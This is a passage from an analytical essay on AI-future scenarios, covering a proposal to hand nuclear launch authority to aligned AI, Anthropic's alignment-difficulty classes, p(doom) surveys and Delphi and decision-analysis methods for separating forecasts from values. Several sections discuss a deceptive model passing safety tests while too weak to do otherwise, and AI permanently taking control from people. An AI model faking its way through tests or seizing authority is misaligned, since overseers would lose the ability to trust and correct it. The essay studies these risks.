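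Other disputes about Plan A are also mostly about likelihood. Mowshowitz says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan outright, since it would require large sacrifices to avoid a danger they don't believe in. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but likes that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A largely because it expects a complete shutdown to be unstable. Soares and the group both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about how hard alignment is and how long a treaty would last. Better evidence could in principle change either side's mind.

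### Final authority for AI

The end of Plan A is harder to divide in this way. Alexander, giving his own opinion, describes people handing over the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. Humans keep the policy layer, so presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day decisions. But an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander argues that once AI is safe, the main remaining dangers come from people.

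How likely the AIs are to be safe is a question of evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that humans will misuse nuclear weapons catastrophically, or about 22% over fifty years. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the AIs passed the tests by deception and would cause a catastrophe of the same size. If she cares only about avoiding catastrophe, she should hand the missiles over to the AIs, but she should keep them if she thinks the chance of deception is 30%.

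A colleague could accept all of these numbers and still refuse at 10%, because he thinks people should govern themselves even at some risk. He is accepting 12 extra points of risk for the sake of self-government, and no further test of the AIs would show that he is wrong to do so. (The figures are invented.)

The word "aligned" makes this disagreement easy to miss. If it means pursuing the goals users intend, then an aligned AI working for a president who wants a coup would help with the coup. Alexander's missile guard has to refuse the president, so it must be aligned with something else, perhaps the constitution or the interests of humanity, and somebody has to choose which. Alexander's account does include a period of research and debate about whether AIs should follow governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. But a sentence such as "we will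 hand over power once the AIs are aligned" leaves out that choice and makes the remaining work sound like engineering alone.

Whether people will hand over power to AI is also a different question from whether they should. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge may still expect them to lose control. Evidence that governments were letting AI make more of their decisions would support the forecast of a handover, but it wouldn't help show that the result would be good.

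Even people who agree that humans should stay in charge could disagree about whether Plan A's ending meets that standard. The missile guard has a single task, like an AI that drives a car, but that task is to overrule a head of state, which looks a lot like governing. Humans would control taxes and schools but not the decision to launch. A supporter of Plan A could therefore say that it keeps humans in charge, and a critic could say that it doesn't, even if they agree about every event in the story. They would do better to argue about questions of particular powers, such as whether an AI should be able to block a nuclear launch and whether people could later take that power back.

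### When a scenario changes its own chances

Participants' hopes had no effect on which card came up in the playing-card experiments, but a published plan can affect what happens, because its readers may be able to carry it out. *AI 2027* had millions of readers, according to 80,000 Hours, including US Vice President JD Vance.

It is much harder to show that a scenario changed what its readers did. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after *AI 2040* came out, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition. He found this very encouraging, but didn't claim credit for it. The Hugging Face incident, which became public in the same month, is at least as good an explanation.

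If publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, the forecaster has to allow for that. In an invented example, a US–China deal has a 10% chance if the published forecast is 0%, and the chance rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point of the forecast, because politicians like to join plans that might succeed. Publishing 10% makes the real chance 13%, so the forecast is too low, while publishing 40% makes it 22%, so the forecast is too high. The only accurate forecast is about 14.3%, because publishing it makes the real chance 10 + 0.3 × 14.3, which is also about 14.3%.

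Publishing 40% would make the deal almost eight points more likely than publishing an honest forecast, so a campaigner would be tempted to do it. But that number would be false, and fewer people would believe the campaigner's next forecast. The AI Futures Project seems to have resisted this temptation, since it gives the plan it wants at most a 20% chance.

A warning, by contrast, can succeed by making its forecast wrong, as would happen if governments slowed down because they had read the race ending of *AI 2027*. Anyone who scored only the forecast would then count the warning's success against the group. Conditional forecasts mostly avoid this problem. Kokotajlo's 15% estimate for catastrophe applies only if Plan A goes ahead, so he doesn't need to change the estimate just because more people support the plan. He might need to if a larger coalition also meant stricter inspections.

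A scenario can also make an outcome more likely by taking it for granted. According to Kokotajlo, Ngo argues that the group's constant talk of a race with China strengthens the idea that there is a race to win. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right. He says the group used that framing because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, and the group wanted to offer them a way out. Mowshowitz thinks those policymakers would have dismissed a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries. Nobody has measured either effect, so the group can't know whether describing the race has made a deal with China more or less likely.

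## "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" in alignment strategy and expert surveys

Nate Soares and the AI Futures Project judge Plan A differently partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its research strategy around uncertainty about the same question. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures into three classes by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, but calls them "optimistic", "intermediate" and "pessimistic".

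### What the three classes measure

In an optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023 are largely sufficient for alignment. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. In an intermediate scenario, advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so people must not build one.

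By Anthropic's account, an optimistic scenario can still include a catastrophe, as long as the cause isn't a failure to make AI safe. Anthropic lists misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries among the remaining risks, and expects structural risks to be "one of the biggest sources of risk" if safety failures are unlikely. In the same document, it warns that disruption to jobs and power structures could itself be catastrophic.

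The pessimistic class can turn out better than its name suggests. If everyone heeded the warning not to build very advanced AI, people would keep using weaker systems. AI companies and patients waiting for new treatments would lose a lot, but many others might be content.

In a document about safety research, "optimistic" is reasonable shorthand for good prospects in that research. Anthropic writes that it must prepare for the outcomes it anticipates and "not the ones we hope for", so it clearly distinguishes expecting an outcome from hoping for it. But someone who sees only "optimistic", "intermediate" and "pessimistic" on a slide will probably read them as a ranking of futures. The labels "easy", "hard but solvable" and "practically impossible" would prevent that. Anthropic already uses similar terms to divide the intermediate class into "medium-easy" and "medium-hard" scenarios.

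Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, restated the idea in 2023 as a probability distribution over difficulty. He called the scenarios at one end "easy" but kept "pessimistic" for the other end, which describes an attitude rather than a level of difficulty. The distribution improves on the three categories because a researcher can say how much probability she puts on each level.

An Anthropic employee who answered questions about the strategy that year declined to give official probabilities, but said that views within the company averaged to a roughly even spread because evidence was lacking. As with Dator's four futures, the probabilities in an even spread depend on how one divides the possibilities. The pessimistic class gets 33% if there are three classes, but 25% if medium-easy and medium-hard count separately.

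### Easy alignment under one ruler

How good a future is also depends on who controls the AI. Combining that with difficulty gives four cases:

| | Power is widely spread | One ruler or company has most of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Many groups have AI that does what they ask, including some criminals | The ruler has AI that does what the ruler asks, and may be impossible to remove |
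| Alignment is hard | All developers have to hold back, and one careless developer can cause a catastrophe | One decision can stop development, or gamble with everyone's lives |

Anthropic's optimistic class covers the whole top row, even though success at alignment could remove one of the last checks on a dictator. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, whereas AI that reliably pursues its user's goals would not refuse.

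If alignment is hard, but people recognise this in time and governments halt development, people would miss out on the benefits of better AI but would still govern themselves. Anyone who puts self-government first should prefer this to a future in which alignment is easy but a dictator rules permanently, though someone who puts growth first might prefer the dictator if the economy did well enough.

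A defender of Anthropic's labels could reply that easier alignment is better, all else equal. If alignment were easy, people could still agree to a halt if they wanted one, and they would have other good options too.

But all else is unlikely to be equal, because the difficulty of alignment affects what people do. Fear of losing control of AI gives rivals a shared reason to stop racing, and that reason disappears if alignment is easy. The leader then has more to gain from winning, because the winner gets an obedient system. A dictator could also be less careful with an AI that wouldn't turn on him. On the other hand, easy alignment would free safety researchers for other work, and Anthropic says the company might then help policymakers with structural risks.

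An invented example shows how these effects might balance. Someone who cares mainly about self-government gives easy alignment 9 points if power is widely spread and 1 if a single person rules. She gives hard alignment 7 points if it leads to a halt and 0 if it doesn't. If easy alignment has a 30% chance of ending in one-person rule, its expected score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1, or 6.6 points, and hard alignment is better only if the chance of a halt is above about 94%. If the chance of one-person rule is 70%, the expected score for easy alignment falls to 3.4 points, and hard alignment is better if the chance of a halt is above about 49%.

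Even 49% looks high at the moment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt that they can safely slow down on their own. The AI company employees behind the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), think the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. They want the US government to support developing them, so they evidently don't think the problem is hopeless.

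Most people therefore still have good reason to hope that alignment is easy, and "optimistic" is a defensible name by their standards. But this defence depends on a forecast about governments and companies, which isn't part of the definition of the class. How widely power is spread also still matters. The AI Futures Project's plan addresses both alignment and the concentration of power, since, according to Axios, the group wants to slow research and spread power across more companies and countries.

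### When easy and hard worlds look alike

Some readers of Anthropic's strategy objected in 2023 that actions suited to a scenario where alignment is easy can be dangerous if it is hard. Building larger models quickly and fixing problems as they appear can work if alignment is easy, but the same policy could be fatal if alignment is nearly impossible and dangerous abilities emerge abruptly. One critic added that a company that considers every level of difficulty about equally likely can defend almost any action by citing the scenario in which it makes sense.

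Anthropic gives two reasons for building powerful models anyway: the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and if large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. The critic thought that expecting to be surprised by larger models was a reason not to build them.

The critic is right that an even spread doesn't justify acting as if alignment were moderately hard. Suppose building the next model gains 1 point if alignment is easy and loses 20 if it is practically impossible. If these are the only two possibilities, building the model is worthwhile only if the chance that alignment is practically impossible is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. A 33% chance is far above that. But the loss occurs only if that model is powerful enough to do the damage. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not consider the systems of the time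 an imminent concern, so much of the dispute is about how to tell when that has changed.

This is difficult because, as Anthropic warns, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model with goals of its own could behave well on every test while it was too weak to do otherwise. Suppose a company considers the easy and the impossible worlds equally likely. A model passes its safety tests 95% of the time in the easy world and 90% of the time in the impossible one, where it is only pretending to be safe. A pass then raises the probability of the easy world only from 50% to 51%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90).

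A test that a deceptive model passed only 20% of the time would raise the probability to 83%. Anthropic hopes to get such tests from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, so that researchers don't have to rely on behaviour alone. It expects that telling the two worlds apart will be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible with other approaches.

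The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" make this problem easier to overlook. A manager who hears that a model passed every test will naturally call that grounds for optimism, though the results would be nearly the same in the most pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic's rule is to assume that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

### What Anthropic has said since

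Later that year Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, wrote in a statement to a US Senate forum that creating safe AI might turn out to be "easy", but that it was crucial to prepare for "less optimistic scenarios" (Kaplan, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). Within one sentence, his wording changes from a term for difficulty to a term for mood.

In 2026 Anthropic's public warnings were more about speed. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company thinks it and its rivals should prepare to slow down together in case AI systems start to create the next generation of AI. Kaplan also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

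Neither of these positions requires alignment to be especially hard. For strategy, the difficulty of alignment depends partly on how much time is left for research, so a slowdown could move the world from Anthropic's pessimistic class to its intermediate one even if the technical facts stayed the same.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). This personal estimate doesn't show how hard he thinks alignment is. Someone could reach 10.5% by assuming a 15% chance that alignment is impossible and a 70% chance that companies would build the systems anyway. Someone else could reach the same figure by assuming a 50% chance that alignment is hard but possible and a 21% chance that companies would neither solve it nor stop.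 The first person would probably want a halt, while the second might prefer to spend more on research.

### Optimists who think extinction is possible

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. One question told participants to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run impacts on humanity:

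- extremely good, such as people flourishing much more than before
- on balance good
- roughly neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, such as human extinction

The median probability was 10% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one. Sixty-eight percent of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues call this group net optimists. Yet 48% of the net optimists, about a third of everyone who answered, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

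In the preprint of the same survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conclude that these views are too complex for an "optimism vs pessimism" axis. A simpler survey can hide this complexity. In 2023, another group asked 216 computer science professors how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic. Those answers don't show how many of the professors thought extinction had a 5% chance.

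Counting net optimists also ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. Suppose a researcher gives the five outcomes 10%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. She is a net optimist by 60% to 20%. If she values the outcomes at 50, 5, 0, −5 and −100 points, however, the average is −3. She expects a good result and could still reasonably prefer that nobody build the machines. (The figures are invented.)

The middle categories have another problem, because the survey doesn't specify what makes an outcome "on balance good". Two researchers might both expect a future in which AI does all the work and everyone lives on a government dividend. If one values comfort and the other values paid work, they could enter the same probability, one under "good" and the other under "bad", and their answers would look like different forecasts. This affects the extreme categories less, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction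 is bad.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in another question, which asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Among participants, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This scenario resembles the top right cell of the table of difficulty and power, but the 73% isn't an estimate of its likelihood. Participants may have thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

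A clearer question was what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make participants "most optimistic for humanity's future". About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. About a third of these researchers would therefore reject a report's use of "optimistic" to mean fast.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. More researchers may now favour a slower pace, but the two results don't establish a trend, because favouring a slowdown isn't quite the same as feeling most optimistic at a slower speed.

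### How the wording changes the estimate

The 2023 survey also asked about extinction more directly. Each participant received at most one of three versions:

| Event | Participants | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
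| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction caused by an inability to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Its median was nevertheless twice as high, as in 2022. Naming a cause may have made the event easier to picture and therefore seem more likely, as the research on imagined scenarios would suggest. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either median as precise.

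The sample is another source of uncertainty, because only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance would represent only about 20% of the field. He called that a significant revision, but it would still leave one researcher in five with this view. Grace and colleagues also found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates.

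AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, with 1,580 researchers. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the median had doubled to 10%. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% without a large change in most people's views.

Other researchers have put similar questions to different groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the AI Impacts wording to question 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers are hardly independent evidence, since the models learn from text that people wrote, quite possibly including reports of these surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for people attending an event at Harvard. These respondents were self-selected, and the question included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis,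 which may have led them to ignore possible government intervention.

| Who answered | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, in 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
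| AI researchers in December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Language models in 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | About 10% |
| Harvard audience before the event | Much the same, with "unimpeded" added | 40–60% |

The highest of these answers is more than a hundred times the lowest. The superforecasters' question was narrower than the Harvard audience's and had a deadline, but that can't explain all of the difference, because the AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave a figure about eight times as high.

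### What counts as "doom"

People often call all such numbers "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Interest in the term grew after warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026, which prompted explainers such as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). But the definition of doom varies. Globaia counts at least four questions behind published figures: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

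One person can give very different answers to these without changing her mind about anything. Suppose she expects the following, using invented numbers:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 4% |
| AI takes control for good, and people live badly | 3% |
| AI takes control for good, and people live well | 10% |
| A human dictator uses AI to rule for good | 6% |
| None of these | 77% |

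Her p(doom) is 4% if doom means extinction, 17% if it means that people permanently lose control to AI, including by dying, and 13% if it means that people die or live under lasting oppression. Under the AI Impacts wording, her answer could be 7%, 13%, 17% or 23%, depending on whether "severe disempowerment" includes a comfortable life without power and whether it includes life under a human dictator.

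Better evidence about AI can't settle those last two questions. Someone who thinks people should eventually hand authority to AI might welcome the 10% outcome, while someone who puts self-government first would count it as doom. A p(doom) figure therefore depends on a value judgment as well as a forecast, unless the person giving it has said which outcomes it includes.

Later reports of an estimate often omit the definition of the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. On the same page, it reports the AI Impacts mean of 14.4% as a risk of extinction, though the question also covered severe disempowerment. If the answer of the person in the example were reported this way, their 4% chance of extinction could appear as high as 23%.

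Headlines can do the same without numbers. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quotes him under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano may well think that loss of control would lead to extinction, but that isn't in the sentence Chivers quotes, and in the example people survive in most of the futures where AI takes control.

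## Recording likelihood and desirability separately

The person whose p(doom) could be anything from 4% to 23% could avoid this problem by publishing her whole list of outcomes, with a probability for each and a separate note of how bad she thinks it is. Readers could then apply their own definition of doom. Planners have had methods for keeping such records since about 1970, though they developed them for areas such as civil defence, highways and water supply.

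### Two scales on one questionnaire

Early Delphi studies mostly dealt with technical subjects and looked for agreement among similar experts. Murray Turoff, an American systems analyst, introduced a variant called the policy Delphi in 1969. He reported on it in 1970 and describes it in a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). Turoff thought that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees", so the organisers of a policy Delphi look for the strongest opposing views and leave the decision to somebody else.

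Respondents rate each proposal on at least two scales. Desirability runs from "very desirable" to "very undesirable", and feasibility from "definitely feasible" to "definitely unfeasible". Each scale has four defined points. A definitely feasible proposal, for example, needs no further research and faces no political roadblocks. Turoff left out a neutral point because he wanted respondents to think until they could take a side, but they can always answer "no judgment".

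In one of Turoff's examples, the Canadian Department of Public Works was allocating office space by the average salary of the employees who would use it. The department asked respondents for alternatives, such as allocating space by function, and had them vote on how desirable and how feasible each was. Turoff found that people usually have most to say about proposals that are desirable but unfeasible, or the reverse, and that the discussion may produce new options. On a single scale from "bad idea" to "good idea", a proposal that everyone wants and nobody can carry out might get the same middling score as an easy one that people don't much care about.

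An option can be feasible but unlikely. For example, an AI company might easily be able to publish all its safety tests but be unlikely to do so. Turoff suggested then asking how probable each desirable option is if people take certain actions, which is closer to what a scenario team needs. His feasibility scale also partly measures desirability, because a proposal has to be acceptable to the public to count as definitely feasible. That is fine if respondents are predicting how other people will react, but some will probably report their own reaction.

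Turoff also wanted to know whether people disagree about an option because they are uncertain about its consequences or because they have different interests. He warned that telling the two apart could take fairly sophisticated methods, since people don't always know their own motives. In 1970, the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran an exercise on civil defence in which respondents circled "could" or "could not" in some items and "should" or "should not" in others. Respondents also wrote the strongest arguments they could for each side. The organisers started with about seventy items and got back roughly eight times as much material as they sent out.

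Delphi studies can now include separate ratings of probability, desirability and impact, according to a methods paper by Schmalz and colleagues. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes a similar approach to AI. Members of the public rated 71 statements about the next decade, judging separately whether they expected each to come true and how positive or negative it would be. A chart of the two ratings shows which developments people expect but dislike, which a question about "optimism" would miss.

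*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public's expectations for 71 AI topics with those of academic AI experts. The correlation was 0.734, so the two groups ordered the topics fairly similarly. But the public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than the experts did. These ratings cover only likelihood, so the gap doesn't mean the experts mind extinction less.

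People's judgments of likelihood can depend on what they want, even when a survey asks about the two separately. Ecken and colleagues found that Delphi panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted. But Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found no consistent bias of this kind in a large Delphi survey that helped the European Union plan its research funding. When more participants chose arguments that a development was desirable, the group didn't expect it any sooner. Participants could see each other's arguments, which may have restrained wishful thinking. Cuhls and colleagues also looked at expected dates instead of probabilities, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The researchers could look for the bias only because they had recorded both what people expected and what they wanted.

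### Multiplying probabilities by scores

Decision analysis combines the two records again, but in the open. The analyst lists the options, the futures that could follow, the probability of each future under each option and a score for how good each future is. The expected score of an option is the sum of probability times score over all the futures:

E = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest E. The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks formal rules like this suit institutions where people agree on goals and have to justify their decisions carefully (Gelman 2005, in *Questions about Futarchy*). The three groups of officials in the earlier example don't agree on goals, so each group needs its own calculation.

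Their four futures were a plateau with wide access (P), rapid progress controlled by a few firms (C), rapid progress with authority handed to AI (H) and progress slowed by a treaty (S). Suppose forecasters give the futures probabilities of 20%, 45%, 15% and 20%. With the growth group's scores of 3, 8, 9 and 5, the expected score is 0.20 × 3 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.20 × 5, or 6.55.

The government then considers campaigning for the treaty. Supporters expect this to change the probabilities to 20%, 30%, 10% and 40%. Some sceptics think that talk of a treaty would make companies rush to hand work to AI before the rules arrived, and that the probabilities would become 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%. (All the figures are invented.)

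| Forecast | Growth first | Human self-government | Avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 6.55 | 4.35 | 4.85 |
| Campaign, as supporters expect | 5.90 | 5.30 | 6.10 |
| Campaign, as sceptics expect | 6.80 | 3.85 | 4.45 |

If everybody accepts the supporters' forecast, the growth group opposes the campaign and the other two groups favour it, so their disagreement is about values. The campaign would move 15 percentage points of probability from C to S and 5 from H to S. The growth group considers both changes a loss, so better evidence that the treaty would work would strengthen its opposition.

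People in the self-government group favour the campaign if they expect it to succeed, but not if they expect it to backfire. They want the same things but disagree about facts, so they could usefully study how companies behaved during earlier treaty negotiations.

A growth official who fears that the campaign would work might vote against it alongside a self-government sceptic who fears that it would fail. They would look like allies, but the sceptic would change sides if new evidence showed that treaties of this kind usually succeed.

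Many officials will care about both growth and self-government. On the supporters' forecast, the campaign loses 0.65 points on growth and gains 0.95 on self-government, so these officials should favour it if they give growth less than about 59% of the weight. An official who gives growth 55% would therefore vote differently from one who gives it 65%, even though their priorities are fairly similar.

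People with the same values may score a scenario differently because they disagree about what it would contain. For example, of two people who put self-government first, one might give scenario C a 3 because she expects a few powerful firms to capture the government, while the other might give it a 6 because he expects elections to keep those firms in check. The team should therefore ask for a sentence of explanation with every score.

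Multiplying the scores by probabilities also requires that they reflect preferences between gambles. If the growth group gives P, C and H scores of 3, 8 and 9, it should be indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a five-in-six chance of H and a one-in-six chance of P, because the gamble's expected score is also 8. Anyone who would much rather have C for certain should give C a higher score. Few people find it easy to make such comparisons about the future of civilisation, so nobody should base a decision on small differences in expected scores.

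### Finding where a policy fails

Decision analysis needs probabilities, and the forecasters may disagree too much to supply them. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, starts from the policy instead, as in the earlier case of a port deciding whether to build a sea wall. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

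The method grew out of arguments at RAND about computer models of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands to fight Argentina, sceptics challenged the models' defenders to predict the war. The defenders declined because they thought the models provided insight, not predictions. Lempert and his colleagues came to think that the sceptics should have asked whether a model could have helped the British decide which forces to send and how to use them.

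In robust decision making, analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the possible policies and the uncertain factors. They run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and mark the runs in which it misses the goals. An algorithm searches for a short description of what those runs have in common, such as "demand grows fast and rainfall drops". That cluster of runs becomes a scenario. The analysts can then adjust the policy to cope with the scenario and test it again.

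In an early study, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They kept 1,611 combinations of input values that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. For every combination they calculated each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best of the four. Taxes and subsidies together did well across a wide range of futures and had the smallest maximum regret.

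A scenario found this way is named for the conditions in which a policy fails, so it is hard to call it something like "dystopia" by accident. The method also addresses Daniel Paleka's complaint about *Five Worlds of AI*, that sorting futures by outcome gives nobody anything to act on. Lempert's (2020) slides list ways in which expert-chosen scenarios can fall short, including bias, a false sense of shared understanding, and stories unconnected to a decision. He wants the analysis to produce the scenarios rather than start from them. But a policy can only fail relative to a goal, so the method still involves a value judgment, made at an earlier step where people can see it.

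No model of AI politics is good enough to run 1,611 times, but an alignment team could do a rough version by hand. It could list the conditions under which a treaty would fail, such as a country hiding a large data centre or better algorithms letting small computers do the work of big ones. The team could then look for the chance of success above which each group should favour the campaign. If the campaign either goes as supporters expect or backfires as sceptics expect, that threshold is about 35% for the self-government group and about 24% for the group worried about catastrophe. Forecasters who put the chance of success at 50% and 80% don't need to resolve their disagreement for these two groups, because both estimates are above both thresholds.

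If nobody will give even a rough probability, the choice depends on a decision rule, and people can reasonably prefer different rules. If the self-government group chooses the option with the better worst case, it rejects the campaign, because its expected score could fall to 3.85, compared with 4.35 without the campaign. If the group minimises its largest possible regret, it favours the campaign, because it risks losing 0.50 points if the campaign backfires but would give up 0.95 by not running a campaign that would have worked. Both rules use the same scores and forecasts, so choosing between them is another value judgment, about how cautious to be.

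### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes building this separation into government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on which policies would raise it. One market would estimate welfare if a proposal passes, and another would estimate it if the proposal fails. Once the decision was made, bets in the market that didn't apply would be cancelled. If estimated welfare were clearly higher with the proposal, it would become law. For the treaty campaign, representatives would have to decide how much weight to give growth, and traders would estimate how the campaign changes the probabilities.

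Conditional prices don't necessarily show what a policy causes. Countries tend to sign treaties when relations are already good, so a market might predict high welfare if they sign an AI treaty, even if the treaty itself wouldn't improve welfare. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, considers this fatal to the idea unless someone adds costly fixes. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will reveal what B is, then flip whichever coin has the higher price. Bets on B will therefore almost certainly be cancelled unless B always lands heads, so traders can safely pay nearly the full prize for them. When somebody ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A, although A was more likely to land heads.

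Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the example but attributes the problem to timing, since prices mislead if important information arrives after people trade and before the decision. He proposes announcing the time of a decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. This seems workable for a decision a government can take on a set day, but less so for a treaty that depends on years of talks with another country.

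An alignment team can apply the basic idea without betting markets by using one process to decide what it wants and another to decide what it expects.

### A procedure for an alignment team

The steps below combine parts of these methods. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

1. Define each future by things that people could observe. For C, this might be a few companies' share of the world's AI computing power on a given date. The definitions shouldn't overlap, and the list needs an entry for "none of these". (The four futures leave out rapid progress with many developers, so the example gives it a probability of zero, which a real team shouldn't do.) Defined events are standard practice in forecasting. Turoff also found that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, and advised organisers to split compound statements and try the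 questionnaire on colleagues first.

2. Give each future a descriptive label. A quick check is to ask two people with different priorities whether the name sounds like good news. Neutral names have a long record in climate research, but their effect on readers is untested.

3. Collect probabilities before showing anybody a ranking. Forecasters should write down percentages alone, then see an anonymous summary with reasons and revise their answers. Delphi researchers have studied the rounds of revision extensively, and the experiments with playing cards support asking for percentages instead of yes-or-no predictions. Putting the probabilities first is an untested precaution. It stops a team leader's ranking from influencing the forecasts, but forecasters will still know what they themselves hope for.

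4. Let people with different value profiles score the futures. Each profile should state its standard, whose lives it covers and over what period. Decision analysts routinely score options against several objectives, but there is no tested rule for choosing the profiles. An AI company should at least recruit some people who don't work there. The forecasters should also give scores, privately, so that the team can run the check for desirability bias that Ecken and colleagues propose.

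5. Publish both records, with the spread of answers as well as the averages. The entry for S might read "Treaty limits AI training: 20% (forecasts from 8% to 35%); growth 5, self-government 7, avoiding catastrophe 9". Turoff warned that if organisers don't explore a strong minority view, the dissenters often drop out and leave an artificial consensus. The survey of 71 statements shows that publishing both ratings is practical. Nobody knows whether it makes readers judge scenarios any better.

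6. If the team recommends a scenario, it should mark it as a recommendation, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2040*, and state which value profile it relied on and how likely it thinks the scenario is. Shell's labelling of Horizon is a precedent for the mark, though not for the probability. The effect of such marks on readers is also untested.

Dator's workshops already ask the two questions separately. The main additions here are the order, the several value profiles and the published record.

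After an event such as a new model release or a failed summit, the team updates the probabilities, but it changes a desirability score only if it can write down a separate reason. Without this rule, a team could unknowingly start rating a scenario as more desirable just because it now seems more likely.

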